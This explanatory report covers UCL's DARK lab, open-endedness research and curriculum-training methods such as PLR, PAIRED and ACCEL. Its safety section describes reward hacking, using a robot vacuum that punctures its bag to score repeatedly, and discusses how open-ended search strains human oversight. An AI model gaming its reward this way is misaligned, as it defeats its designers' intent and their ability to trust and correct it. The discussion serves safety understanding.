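# UCL's DARK lab and the safety of open-ended AI

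## The lab and the research tradition it belongs to

The Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge Lab (DARK) is a research group in the Centre for Artificial Intelligence at University College London (UCL). It works on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. Its principal investigator, Tim Rocktäschel, has combined his UCL professorship with a research post at Google DeepMind, according to his podcast biography, TWIML AI's *Tim Rocktäschel*. The group's main interest is open-ended AI, which roughly means systems that keep producing new behaviours, tasks or discoveries instead of finishing one fixed task and stopping. People who want machines to invent things have good reason to want such systems, but a designer who cannot foresee what a system will produce cannot check beforehand that the product is safe.

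The UCL DARK Lab describes its subject as complex open-ended environments with "a constant stream of novel observations without reliable reward functions". Agents in such environments often have to create their own curricula by choosing what to practise next. They also have to handle outside knowledge, natural language and hard exploration problems, in which useful feedback is rare. The description does not use the word "safety", and someone who had read nothing else about DARK would take it for a group that tries to make AI more capable.

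On 19 February 2024, UCL's DARK lab announced that five of its papers had been accepted. Two were about planning and control, one of them for humanoid robots. The other three were about what happens to language models when developers adjust them after their initial training, a central question for making such models behave well. Of the five former doctoral students the lab listed by 2025, one went on to the AI company Anthropic and another to the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 2026 DARK became one of five groups in BOLD, a publicly funded lab across three universities, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*.

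### Rewards, policies and agents

A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The robot moves about, its sensors detect its surroundings, and now and then it receives a number called the reward, such as one point for each gram of dirt it picks up. Reinforcement learning adjusts the robot's behaviour over many attempts to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next, such as turning left when there is a wall ahead. The designer writes the formula for the points, known as the reward function, and training finds a policy that scores well on it.

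A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people reuse for many tasks. Language models are the main example. If a robot vacuum has one, its owner can ask in plain English for the kitchen to be clean before the guests arrive. A language model becomes a language-model agent when it acts over many steps with tools, memory or code. In the vacuum, the agent might look up the floor map, send the robot to the kitchen, record that the door was shut and try again an hour later.

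Grams of dirt collected is a passable reward for a vacuum cleaner, but nobody knows how to write a reward formula for "discover something interesting". The environments DARK mentions when describing itself are closer to the second case, and researchers had been trying to build programs for them long before the lab existed.

### From artificial life to novelty search

The idea of open-endedness comes from artificial life, a field that recreates lifelike processes in software. It starts from the observation that evolution on Earth resembles a single run of a single algorithm, which has produced photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence and still has not stopped. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions and breed from the better ones, but most run for perhaps a couple of days and then settle on a solution or get stuck, as Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) pointed out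 in *Open-endedness*.

Artificial-life researchers tried to close this gap by building small artificial worlds and running evolution in them. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991, the organisms are computer programs that copy themselves inside a shared memory. Ray designed the first replicator by hand and gave the programs no task beyond surviving and replicating. Parasites evolved, then hyperparasites that preyed on the parasites, and an arms race followed. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) treats Tierra as typical of this approach, which its practitioners call open-ended evolution.

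It was hard to say whether any of these worlds had succeeded. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed measurements called activity statistics to gauge how open-ended a system is. Alastair Channon's world, Geb, met the test's highest standard, yet these worlds still fell visibly far short of nature. Their creatures learned to chase one another or to grow faster, and not much else happened. Some researchers concluded that the tests failed to measure what mattered, and a long argument about definitions followed, with Russell Standish stressing novelty and Carlo Maley stressing growing complexity. Stanley and colleagues suspected that open-endedness is partly subjective. For example, gears on a bicycle count as an innovation only in a world that has hills, and only for someone who wants to get up them. Later formal work built on this idea by defining open-endedness relative to an observer.

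Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman then separated the question from artificial worlds. Their algorithm, novelty search, works on almost any problem where a candidate's behaviour can be described. For example, each candidate might be a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged robot. The algorithm runs the candidate, records the robot's gait, and compares it with the gaits the search has already produced. A candidate whose gait differs enough gets more chances to reproduce, with variations, and the cycle starts again. How well the robot walks does not affect selection.

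### Why a search without a goal can get further

Novelty search started with robots that could not walk and evolved robots that could. Surprisingly, these walked significantly better on average than the robots from a conventional search that bred the best walkers.

The explanation depends on what Stanley and colleagues call stepping stones, which are intermediate discoveries that lead to something valuable but do not yet score well on the measure in use. Their example is a precursor to wings. A search that rewards speed on the ground discards it because it makes nothing faster. A simpler example is a maze in which a robot earns more the closer it gets to the exit in a straight line, and a dead end lies just behind the exit wall. The search will drive every robot into the dead end and keep it there, because the real route first leads away from the exit, which lowers the reward. Novelty search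 moves on from the dead end because going there again earns nothing once a few robots have visited it.

Novelty search differs from random search because it uses information about what has already happened. Random changes to a walking robot mostly produce robots that fall over, and a random search will keep producing the same falls. Novelty search stops exploring falls it has already found. Once it has used up the easy ways of falling, the behaviours that are still new tend to involve staying upright for a while.

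The walking result shows that an objective can mislead a search, but not that objectives usually do. Where each small improvement leads towards the goal, aiming straight at it should be quicker. Novelty search also has some direction, because somebody has to decide which features of behaviour count when two candidates are compared. A designer who records gaits will get new gaits but not, say, new ways of saving battery power.

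Its inventors also acknowledged that it eventually runs out of interesting behaviours to find. A robot can walk in only so many ways before the results become silly, and a maze has only so many places to go. After that, the search can keep producing jittery, disordered movements almost indefinitely, which are new but not interesting. Stanley and colleagues judged that the methods of the time would inevitably stop producing anything interesting within days.

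Two lines of work grew out of this. One of them, quality-diversity search, restored a measure of quality. It looks for many different kinds of solution and keeps the best example of each kind. In a search for robot gaits, for example, a limping gait competes only with other limping gaits. Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and two co-authors used the method to evolve a broad repertoire of gaits for a robot in a single run of the algorithm. When the robot was damaged, it could draw on the repertoire and quickly find a gait that still worked. Cully is now one of BOLD's leaders, along with Rocktäschel.

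The other line of research addressed the fixed supply of problems. In nature, solutions create new problems, which make room for further solutions. As Stanley and colleagues put it, "you can't get giraffes if you don't have trees". Novelty search finds new solutions but does not create new challenges. In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Stanley tried to produce both by evolving two populations side by side, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer through mazes. Members of each population could reproduce if they met a minimal standard set by the other. The mazes grew more complex and the networks evolved to solve them. In the 2017 essay, Stanley and colleagues speculated that, given enough computing power and a billion years, the process might arrive at mazes the size of the solar system. They were unsure whether that would count as open-endedness in the full sense. The doubt seems fair,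 since the process would still produce only mazes and networks that solve them.

### From a grand challenge to AI that designs AI

The same essay, which appeared in December 2017, called open-endedness a grand challenge that almost nobody had heard of. It also argued that a process may be simpler to build than the things it generates, an idea that has since shaped the field. Nobody can write down the trillions of connections in a human brain, but the evolutionary process that produced it may be short enough to program. If so, open-endedness could be a route to human-level AI, possibly the best one. The argument rests on a single precedent, evolution, which took billions of years and a whole planet. A process that is easy to describe may still require an impractical amount of time and computation.

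Meanwhile, mainstream machine learning researchers were moving in the same direction for their own reasons. They had begun to automate parts of their work, such as the design of neural networks, and to train systems that learn how to learn. In 2019 Clune took this trend to its end point by proposing AI-generating algorithms, which would combine machine learning with open-ended search and aim at general AI. Ecoffet and colleagues, including Clune, describe the goal as a search that takes over the activities of the whole AI research community. They argue that such a search would have to be open-ended, for the same reason as in the earlier example of wings. For many years researchers could not tell that deep neural networks would prove useful, and a search that kept only what already scored well would probably have dropped them. The idea survived because different schools of researchers were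 pursuing different ideas at once.

Researchers in open-endedness discussed safety early, and at first with hope. Stanley and colleagues suggested that putting human values into mathematics for a powerful AI might be harder than working out which surroundings encourage such values to evolve, and building an artificial world where "gentle cooperation naturally flourishes". They reasoned that an open-ended process gave humans their values in the first place. The same process also gave humans their cruelty, and the essay included no experiment showing that a designer could get one without the other. Lehman, who co-wrote the essay, returned to the subject in a 2020 paper with Clune and Adrien Ecoffet. They were more worried, and asked whether anyone can control the creativity of an open-ended search well enough to keep its products safe.

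### Three kinds of safety problem

Ecoffet and colleagues use "AI safety" to mean the search for technical remedies when an AI system's behaviour departs from what its designer intended. Even without a bug, a system can fully meet its objective and still not do what its designer wanted. The researchers adopt Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini's 2018 division of such failures into three kinds and explain it with the example of a robot vacuum.

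A specification problem is a gap between the goal the designer had in mind and the behaviour that training favours. For example, a robot vacuum that earns points for collecting dirt may discover that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly, which earns a high score but leaves the floor dirty. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well on a measure while failing at what the measure was for.

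In a robustness problem, a system fails because it encounters circumstances its training did not cover. For example, a robot vacuum that never saw a vase in training breaks one because it has learned nothing about fragile objects. Its reward function may have been sensible for every room in its training.

Assurance problems concern whether the people in charge can understand what the system is doing and keep control of it. In the vacuum example, they include whether an engineer can read the vacuum's policy and work out that it is about to puncture the bag, and whether the owner can switch the machine off easily and safely when it does.

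All three problems can arise in a household appliance with one fixed job, so none is specific to open-ended AI. But two of them closely match DARK's description of its own subject. Where no reliable reward function exists, any reward a researcher writes down is a proxy, and an agent can earn it without doing what was intended, as with the punctured bag. An agent that never stops receiving new observations will also keep meeting things it has not seen before, as with the vase. The lab may intend both phrases only to describe interesting research conditions, but specification and robustness fail under those same conditions. This is the clearest way in which the lab's work bears on safety, whatever the aim of a given paper.

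Nothing in the lab's description of itself corresponds to assurance, although open-ended search makes assurance especially difficult. An engineer can watch one robot vacuum cleaner for a week before it goes on sale, but a search that generates thousands of different policies, along with the rooms they train in, produces new candidates faster than anyone can watch them.

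## What makes a system open-ended

Artificial-life researchers had long suspected that open-endedness depends partly on the observer. Rocktäschel and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024). They call a system open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact is any single output, such as an aircraft design, a policy for playing a game or a scientific paper.

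### The definition

The system produces artifacts one after another: X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An observer watches up to time t and then predicts some later artifact, X_T. The loss, written ℓ(t,T), measures how wrong the prediction is. So t marks the moment when the observer stopped watching, and T marks the artifact to predict. Novelty is the condition

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

where E means the average over any randomness in the system. In words, pick any moment for the observer to stop learning and any artifact after that. Somewhere further on there is always another artifact that this observer will, on average, predict worse.

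Learnability is the condition

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

Here the artifact, X_T, stays the same while the observer's experience changes. An observer who has seen more of the sequence predicts X_T better than one who has seen less.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research lab whose artifacts are papers and a student elsewhere who reads them. The papers are novel because a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics far out of reach. They are also learnable, since each paper becomes easier to anticipate once the student has read the ones before it.

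The formula has no term for how interesting an artifact is, which Hughes and colleagues leave to the observer's choice of loss. A student who studies a paper's method and ignores its font is, in effect, using a loss that counts only mistakes about the method. The observer must choose the loss without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise it could throw the artifacts away, invent a more exciting sequence and credit the system with it.

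### Two noisy televisions

A good definition of open-endedness should exclude pure noise, which is unpredictable but uninteresting. Hughes and colleagues test their definition on a television that shows random static. An observer can learn the statistics of static, but then has nothing more to learn. Every frame comes from the same distribution, so an observer who stops watching now expects the same loss on the next frame as on a frame a year from now. Static therefore fails the definition's novelty requirement.

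Now suppose a remote control regularly switches the television to a new, arbitrarily chosen channel with its own kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the old channels hold no information about the next one. Watching for longer therefore doesn't help the observer predict it, and the system is not learnable. On a strict reading, the system is probably not novel either, because unless the channels get stranger over time, the observer expects the same loss on the tenth unknown channel as on the second.

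### The observer and the time horizon

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but incomprehensible, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them all but find nothing new. Only a human engineering student would find them both novel and learnable.

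Real observers watch for a limited time, so the paper calls a system finitely open-ended if both conditions hold up to some horizon, and infinitely open-ended if they hold however long the observer watches. The observer's own limits may set the horizon. A person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will keep finding surprises that earlier articles help to explain, until their memory fills up. After that, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, and having read more articles no longer helps. If the articles cover only elliptic curve cryptography, the reader will run out of surprises before running out of memory.

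Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers for AI research. They also allow other observers, so that the definition covers AI systems that exceed human abilities and biological evolution, which had no human observers for most of its history.

### Verdicts on four kinds of system

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, counts as open-ended. Its artifacts are the successive policies it produces during training. Human experts find its moves surprising and win more often after studying them, but further training produces policies that beat even the experts who have studied the earlier ones. AlphaGo is open-ended to a human observer, but an oracle that already knew perfect play would never see anything new. Because Go is a finite game, training must also eventually run out of better policies. An open-ended system can still leave parts of the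 game unexplored. Researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, and that are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

DeepMind trained its agent AdA in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, prioritizing tasks from which it could still learn. Successive saved copies of the agent show new abilities in an order that a human can follow. But novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, because the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's neural network are limited. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about one month, and judge that with ten times the computing power it would almost certainly stop being open-ended.

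The verdict on POET, which evolves obstacle courses and trains an agent on each, is similar. Random mutation produces courses that nobody could have predicted, and each mutation is small enough that a course's ancestors are a good guide to it. POET will level off once its agents can cross every kind of terrain its designers' settings allow.

Foundation models trained on a fixed dataset fail the test for the same reason as the television with static. The model has learned the distribution of its data, and an observer could learn it too, after which the model's output would contain nothing new to the observer. Hughes and colleagues add two qualifications. Developers retrain their models on fresh data, some of it from the models' own interactions, so the distribution is not really fixed. A model also responds to its context, the text it is working from, and could in principle keep recombining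 ideas there if something outside the model checked which combinations were valid.

Hughes and colleagues reached these verdicts by argument, without measuring any observer's loss, and they did not use the same observer throughout. They judge AlphaGo open-ended because it surprises human experts, but they judge foundation models not to be open-ended by using an observer who can model the entire training data, which no human can do. They concede that a foundation model may look open-ended to a person with an ordinary memory, but argue that its limits show when the questions are narrowed to, for example, tasks that require planning.

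### A random walk passes the test

Suppose someone tosses a coin every second and takes one step forward for heads and one step back for tails. The artifacts are the walker's positions. An observer who knows the rule and has watched up to step t can do no better than guess that the walker will still be in the same place at step T. If the loss is the squared error, the expected loss is the variance of all the steps in between. Each step has a variance of 1, so

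E[ℓ(t,T)] = T − t

An observer who stops watching the walk at step 10 expects an error of 10 when predicting step 20 and 30 when predicting step 40. The error keeps growing for later steps, so the walk is novel. An observer who watches until step 30 expects an error of only 10 when predicting step 40, so the walk is also learnable. Both conditions hold for every t and T, so the coin-tosser, unlike AdA, is infinitely open-ended.

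Few people would call a random walk open-ended. An observer who updates at every step always expects an error of 1 on the next step, however long the walk has lasted. The observer only ever learns the walker's current position. Unlike the static, where each frame replaces the last, the walk accumulates randomness with every step.

Hughes and colleagues suggest, in an appendix on the subtleties of their definition, that all reasonable observers might eventually agree on which systems are open-ended if their predictions approach an ideal form of inductive reasoning. Even these observers would agree that the walk is open-ended. The paper also gives an alternative definition, based on how many bits an observer needs to record each artifact. The walk meets that definition too, on average, because a longer gap leaves more possible positions, so recording one takes more bits.

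Hughes and colleagues do not discuss a case like this in the appendix, but they consider a more practical form of learnability that excludes it. Under this form, watching for longer should only rarely make a prediction worse. Suppose an observer predicts that in two steps the walker will be where it is now. Half the time the two steps cancel out and the prediction is exactly right. A second observer, who watches the first step before guessing, is always off by one. The extra watching makes the prediction worse half the time, so the walk does not meet the condition. Unfortunately, the same thing can happen in any system where chance plays a large part from one artifact to the next.

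Another possible repair comes from their discussion of curiosity, the tendency of some learning agents to seek out whatever they cannot predict. Such agents can get stuck watching noise. Hughes and colleagues hold that taking the average in their formula removes this problem in principle, but suggest that subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that no amount of learning could remove, may help in practice. Averaging is not enough for the walk, because averaging squared errors leaves the variance in place. Subtraction does work, because all of T − t is irreducible chance. The corrected loss is therefore zero everywhere, and both conditions fail.

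But this fix may exclude too much. The argument that POET is open-ended has the same structure as the argument for the random walk. POET's mutations are random, so distant courses are unpredictable, but each mutation is small, so recent courses are a good guide to the next ones. If the observer discounts all novelty that comes from chance, that also excludes much of POET's novelty. POET most obviously differs from a coin-tosser because its agents learn to cross harder terrain, but neither condition requires improvement.

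### Rival definitions

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make this complaint in general form. An agent can keep generating policies that are novel and learnable, they object, without gaining any information that helps it perform better. Their alternative uses bandits, simple learning problems named after slot machines, in which an agent chooses an action, receives a reward and chooses again. They ask how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given average reward ρ, and call the answer the bit-equivalent of ρ:

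B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward of A is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the chosen action, and I for mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time. This means the agent must be able to keep earning more reward for as long as it keeps learning.

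Most familiar bandits fail this test. With ten slot machines, the only useful thing to learn is which one to pull, and that is a fixed amount of information however long the game lasts. Even an infinite row of machines fails if their payouts are unrelated, because the useful information grows only with the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that passes, the "insatiable linear bandit". It is like an endless row of switches, each of which changes the reward by an unknown amount when it is on. The average switch lowers the reward, but about one in six raises it. An agent can improve forever by testing a few switches, keeping the good ones on and moving along the row, but one that never looks beyond the first hundred eventually stops improving.

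A random walk cannot qualify as open-ended under this definition because it involves no choices or rewards. However, the definition requires a reward, and DARK describes its subject as environments without reliable reward functions. The definition also applies only to bandits so far, where an action has no lasting effect on the world.

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) proposed an earlier, less demanding definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. They call a process open-ended if, at any time you choose, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. They concede that an agent whose goals are to count to ever higher numbers qualifies, at least when the observer has a low standard for novelty. To exclude such cases, they suggest stricter observers, or agents that keep inventing new kinds of goals as well as new goals. They say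 the definition's main limitation is that it doesn't imply progress in performance. Counting doesn't meet the Hughes definition, because an observer who has worked out the rule can predict every later number. The random walk meets both definitions, because it keeps reaching new places.

The definition is also hard to apply in practice, as Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can wait forever to see whether the novelty stops. They propose plotting how many new goals an agent has reached over time and extrapolating the curve. If it flattens towards a fixed number, the agent does not count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues judged AdA in much the same way.

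A decade before the DeepMind paper, Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, had looked for causes instead of symptoms. They proposed four conditions that an evolving world must meet:

- Individuals must pass some nontrivial test before they can reproduce, so that the population cannot slide into triviality. On Earth the test is to build and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.
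- New individuals must create new ways of passing the test, as trees did for giraffes.
- Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world, because no designer could foresee all the opportunities.
- Nothing in the way the world represents individuals should limit how large and complex they can become.

Soros and Stanley tested this in a simulated world called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured shapes, and each gets one attempt to plant itself at a spot that matches its colours. Those that succeed can reproduce, and their bodies add new colours to the world, which gives later creatures new places to plant. When the researchers removed one of the four conditions, evolution in Chromaria stagnated. One experiment cannot establish that all four are necessary in every system, and Soros and Stanley left open whether the four together are enough.

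Hughes and colleagues present learnability as a generalisation of the reproduction test. The generalisation seems to drop the requirement to pass a test, since the random walk is learnable even though the walker never has to pass one. However, the 2014 conditions apply only to populations that reproduce, so they exclude AlphaGo.

Other researchers have adopted the 2024 definition despite its gaps. *ROTATE* (2025) describes a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and uses the definition to argue that the method is open-ended. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) compares several definitions and adopts this one because it suits machine learning and lets researchers describe risks relative to an observer. That is a sensible reason to use it in safety work, since someone who oversees a system wants to know whether they can predict what it will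 do next and whether watching it helps them do so. The random walk matters less for that purpose than for the claim in the DeepMind paper's title.

### Must superhuman AI be open-ended?

The argument behind that title begins with a definition of artificial superhuman intelligence as a system that accomplishes a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. The next premise is that people, individually and as societies, gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. A system that surpasses humans in every area would have to surpass them at this kind of invention too, so it would have to be open-ended.

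The conclusion depends on what "a wide range of tasks" includes. A system could beat every human at a very long list of tasks and never go beyond the list. If endless discovery is itself one of the tasks, the conclusion follows, but more or less by definition.

Hughes and colleagues say that we need systems that are open-ended for humans, which requires the systems' products to stay learnable for humans. They also accept that a superhuman system may outgrow human understanding and would then stop being open-ended for us, though it would presumably still be superhuman. So a superhuman AI's products need not be learnable for humans, although learnability may well be something people should insist on.

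Hughes and colleagues argue that discovery depends on experience, since an inventor proposes something, tests it against evidence and adapts to the result. To learn this from a fixed dataset, a model would need examples that show how ideas and inventions develop, and people seldom record that process neatly or completely. They think such a dataset is possible, but that anyone is unlikely to be able to collect it efficiently in advance. Because existing models learned mainly from fixed data, and good data may run out, they argue that developers will have to add open-endedness deliberately. They suggest doing this through reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatic generation of tasks and evolutionary search. Foundation models would contribute a sense of what humans find interesting, which earlier open-ended systems lacked.

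### The forecast and the mathematics of 2026

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues expected that improving foundation models by scaling alone, on passively collected data, would "soon plateau" and would not be enough to reach superhuman intelligence. They also described the models of the time as limited in their ability to discover new knowledge.

That description is out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists other AI results from the same year. One is a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which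 describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Another is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups.

These results don't refute the forecast, because they didn't come from scaling on passive data alone. Free Press Journal reported that most of the OpenAI results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's "thinking" computation. A model that works on a problem for that long is searching for a solution, whatever it learned beforehand. Search is even more prominent in another example from Genewein and colleagues, an evolutionary system that found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices.

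The pattern of AI's successes also suggests that reinforcement learning and search contribute more to discovery than passive data does. Cao and Yang (2026) observe in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that AI discovery has advanced fastest where answers can be checked easily and automatically, as in mathematics and programming. A checker lets a system try many candidates, keep the ones that work and learn from them. If passive data were the main source of progress, we would expect progress to follow the amount of human writing on a subject more closely than the ease of checking answers.

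It is still unclear how much each ingredient contributed. The search may succeed only because training on human mathematics gave the model such good first guesses. No one knows what would have happened if developers had relied on passive data alone, because they added the other methods before the predicted plateau could appear. The strict form of the forecast therefore remains untested. The argument also predicted that foundation models would start to make discoveries once combined with search and a source of evidence, and that prediction has held up well. Genewein and colleagues, who also work mostly at Google DeepMind, expect something similar to relieve a shortage of data, since models may be able to train on data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world.

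The same results cast some doubt on the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended. OpenAI supplied the 4,000 problems, so the model did not have to decide what was worth proving, and work on a given problem could stop once there was a proof. These fixed tasks still produced a great deal of new mathematics, so AI can evidently make many discoveries before it needs to choose its own questions.

Cao and Yang would call this search within a fixed frame, since people provide the language, the problem and the standard of success. They argue that inventing a concept, such as negative numbers or entropy, is harder. By their test, a new concept must shorten the solutions to a whole family of problems by more than the length of its own description, and must make it possible to solve some problems that could not be solved before. Its value may therefore depend on problems that nobody can yet state,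 and no existing checker can score it. Novelty search faced the same difficulty with stepping stones. If one of the 722 papers contains such a concept, mathematicians may have to use it for years to find out.

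## Training agents on tasks that keep changing

Choosing a practice task for an agent is easier than choosing a research problem, because nobody can tell in advance which research problems will prove worth solving. A practice task is useful if the agent improves by attempting it, and numbers produced during training can help predict whether it will. Environment design uses these numbers to choose or create tasks that suit the agent's current ability.

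The usual alternative, domain randomization, draws tasks at random from a fixed distribution. For example, an agent might learn to navigate mazes, called levels, that a program generates from numbered seeds. A beginner fails almost all of them and an expert finds almost all of them easy, so both spend most of their time on levels that teach them little.

### Replaying the levels that surprise the agent

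*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) proposed keeping a list of past levels and returning to the most instructive ones. All three researchers worked at both UCL and Facebook AI Research. Their method, PLR, requires only that the levels share the same underlying rules and that an old level can be called up by its number. It doesn't need control over how the program generates levels.

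Before each attempt, PLR randomly selects either an unseen level or a replay. If the number of levels is finite, the chance of a replay equals the share of levels the agent has already seen. For example, if the agent has seen 50 of 200 levels, the chance of a replay is one in four.

After each attempt, PLR gives the level a score. The agent keeps an estimate of how much reward it will still collect, and the score measures how far off those estimates were:

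S = (1/T) Σₜ |Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ|, with δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

V(s) is the agent's estimate in situation s, rₖ is the reward at step k, and T is the number of steps. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Each δ is the prediction error at a single step, and λ sets how much weight later errors get. The formula takes absolute values so that positive and negative errors do not cancel out.

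Surprise is a reasonable guide to what the agent can learn. The agent correctly predicts that it will fail in mazes far beyond its ability and succeed in easy ones. Its predictions are wrong mainly in mazes that it solves only some of the time, which are at the edge of its ability.

PLR then ranks the levels by score and gives each a weight of 1/rank, raised to the power 1/β, where β is the temperature. A lower temperature favours the top of the list more strongly. Scores go out of date because they describe the agent as it was when it last played the level. PLR therefore mixes in a second set of probabilities, proportional to each level's staleness, which is the number of attempts at other levels since the agent last played it.

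Suppose there are three levels, the temperature is 1, and staleness makes up 10% of the mixture. The agent has just played level A, and it last played B ten attempts ago and C thirty attempts ago.

| Level | Rank weight | Share by score | Share by staleness | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.491 |
| B | 1/2 | 0.273 | 0.25 | 0.270 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.182 | 0.75 | 0.239 |

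The last column is 0.9 times the score share plus 0.1 times the staleness share. For level C, that is 0.9 × 0.182 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.239.

On their main benchmark, Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which favors high scores much more strongly. It raises each weight to the tenth power, so B's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/1024. A now gets about 90% of the replays, C gets 7.5% and B gets less than 3%. Almost all the practice on B and C comes from the staleness term, which fits their finding that PLR only helped when it used both score and staleness.

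The scoring rule can get stuck on noise, as curious agents do. If the reward in a level depends on a coin toss, the level keeps its high score even though the agent has nothing left to learn there. Jiang and colleagues say a good score should shrink as the agent revisits a level, but their own score would not shrink in this case.

The main benchmark was Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. PLR raised the average test score by 28% over random selection, and by 76% when combined with a method that alters the images during training. The gains were very uneven. The BigFish score rose from 3.7 to 10.9, while the Maze score stayed at 5.5.

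In a separate set of grid mazes with locked doors and obstructions, an agent trained with PLR on 6,000 levels beat one trained on levels drawn at random from all of the roughly 4 billion. Without any information about difficulty, PLR gradually moved the agent towards harder mazes. In the harder set, PLR took about 4,000 updates to find a useful order. These agents are tiny by today's standards, but *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses PLR's rank and staleness to choose its levels.

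### PAIRED and the minimax-regret guarantee

Surprise shows that the agent's estimates are wrong, but not how much better the agent could have done. Regret measures that directly. It is the gap between the agent's score on a task and the best achievable score, which is usually unknown.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Michael Dennis and colleagues described a way to estimate regret with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks. A designer builds a level, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt it. The estimated regret is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. PAIRED trains the designer and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

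PAIRED rewards the designer with the regret, which is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. If the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.2, the designer gets 0.6. A designer rewarded whenever the protagonist failed could wall off the exit of every maze, but under PAIRED it gets 0 for such a maze because both agents score 0. It also gets 0 for a maze that both agents solve equally well. The designer therefore gets more reward for building mazes that are hard but possible, and for building harder ones when the protagonist catches up.

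The goal for the protagonist is a policy that achieves

min over π of max over θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)]

where θ is a level, V*(θ) is the best achievable score on it and V(π, θ) is the score of policy π. This is minimax regret. If the worst regret is 0.1, the agent falls short of the best possible score by at most 0.1 in every level the designer could build, including levels that are very rare.

The guarantee holds if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem does not show that training will reach one, and neural networks that train against each other can cycle through strategies without settling. PAIRED's estimate of regret can also be wrong. If the antagonist fails at a solvable maze, PAIRED records no regret and the designer gets no reward for building it. The guarantee also covers only environments the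 designer can build, so an agent with minimal regret in mazes may still fail at tasks in a kitchen.

Dennis and colleagues found that PAIRED's agents learned more complex behaviour than agents trained with domain randomization or against a designer rewarded only for making them fail. PAIRED's agents also did better in difficult environments they had not trained in.

PAIRED can invent levels but its designer adapts slowly, whereas PLR adapts fast but can only choose among levels it has already encountered. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis, Rocktäschel and three co-authors extended PAIRED's theoretical guarantee at equilibrium to a modified version of PLR. Plain PLR lacks this guarantee. In the modified version, the agent plays new random levels only so that the program can score them, and learns only from replays. This discards experience the agent has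 already collected, but learning from random levels would put part of its training outside the game between agent and designer, and the equilibrium argument would no longer apply.

### ACCEL and POET

Replay works poorly when useful levels are so rare that a random generator almost never produces one. ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues presented in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small changes to levels that have already proved useful. The program picks a level from its list, trains the agent on it and then edits it at random, perhaps by adding a wall. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it. If the estimated regret is high enough, the program adds the edited level to its list and can later edit it again. Over many rounds, an almost empty room can become an intricate maze, and the levels in between are stepping stones like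 those novelty search relies on. Like the modified PLR, ACCEL has a minimax-regret guarantee that depends on reaching equilibrium.

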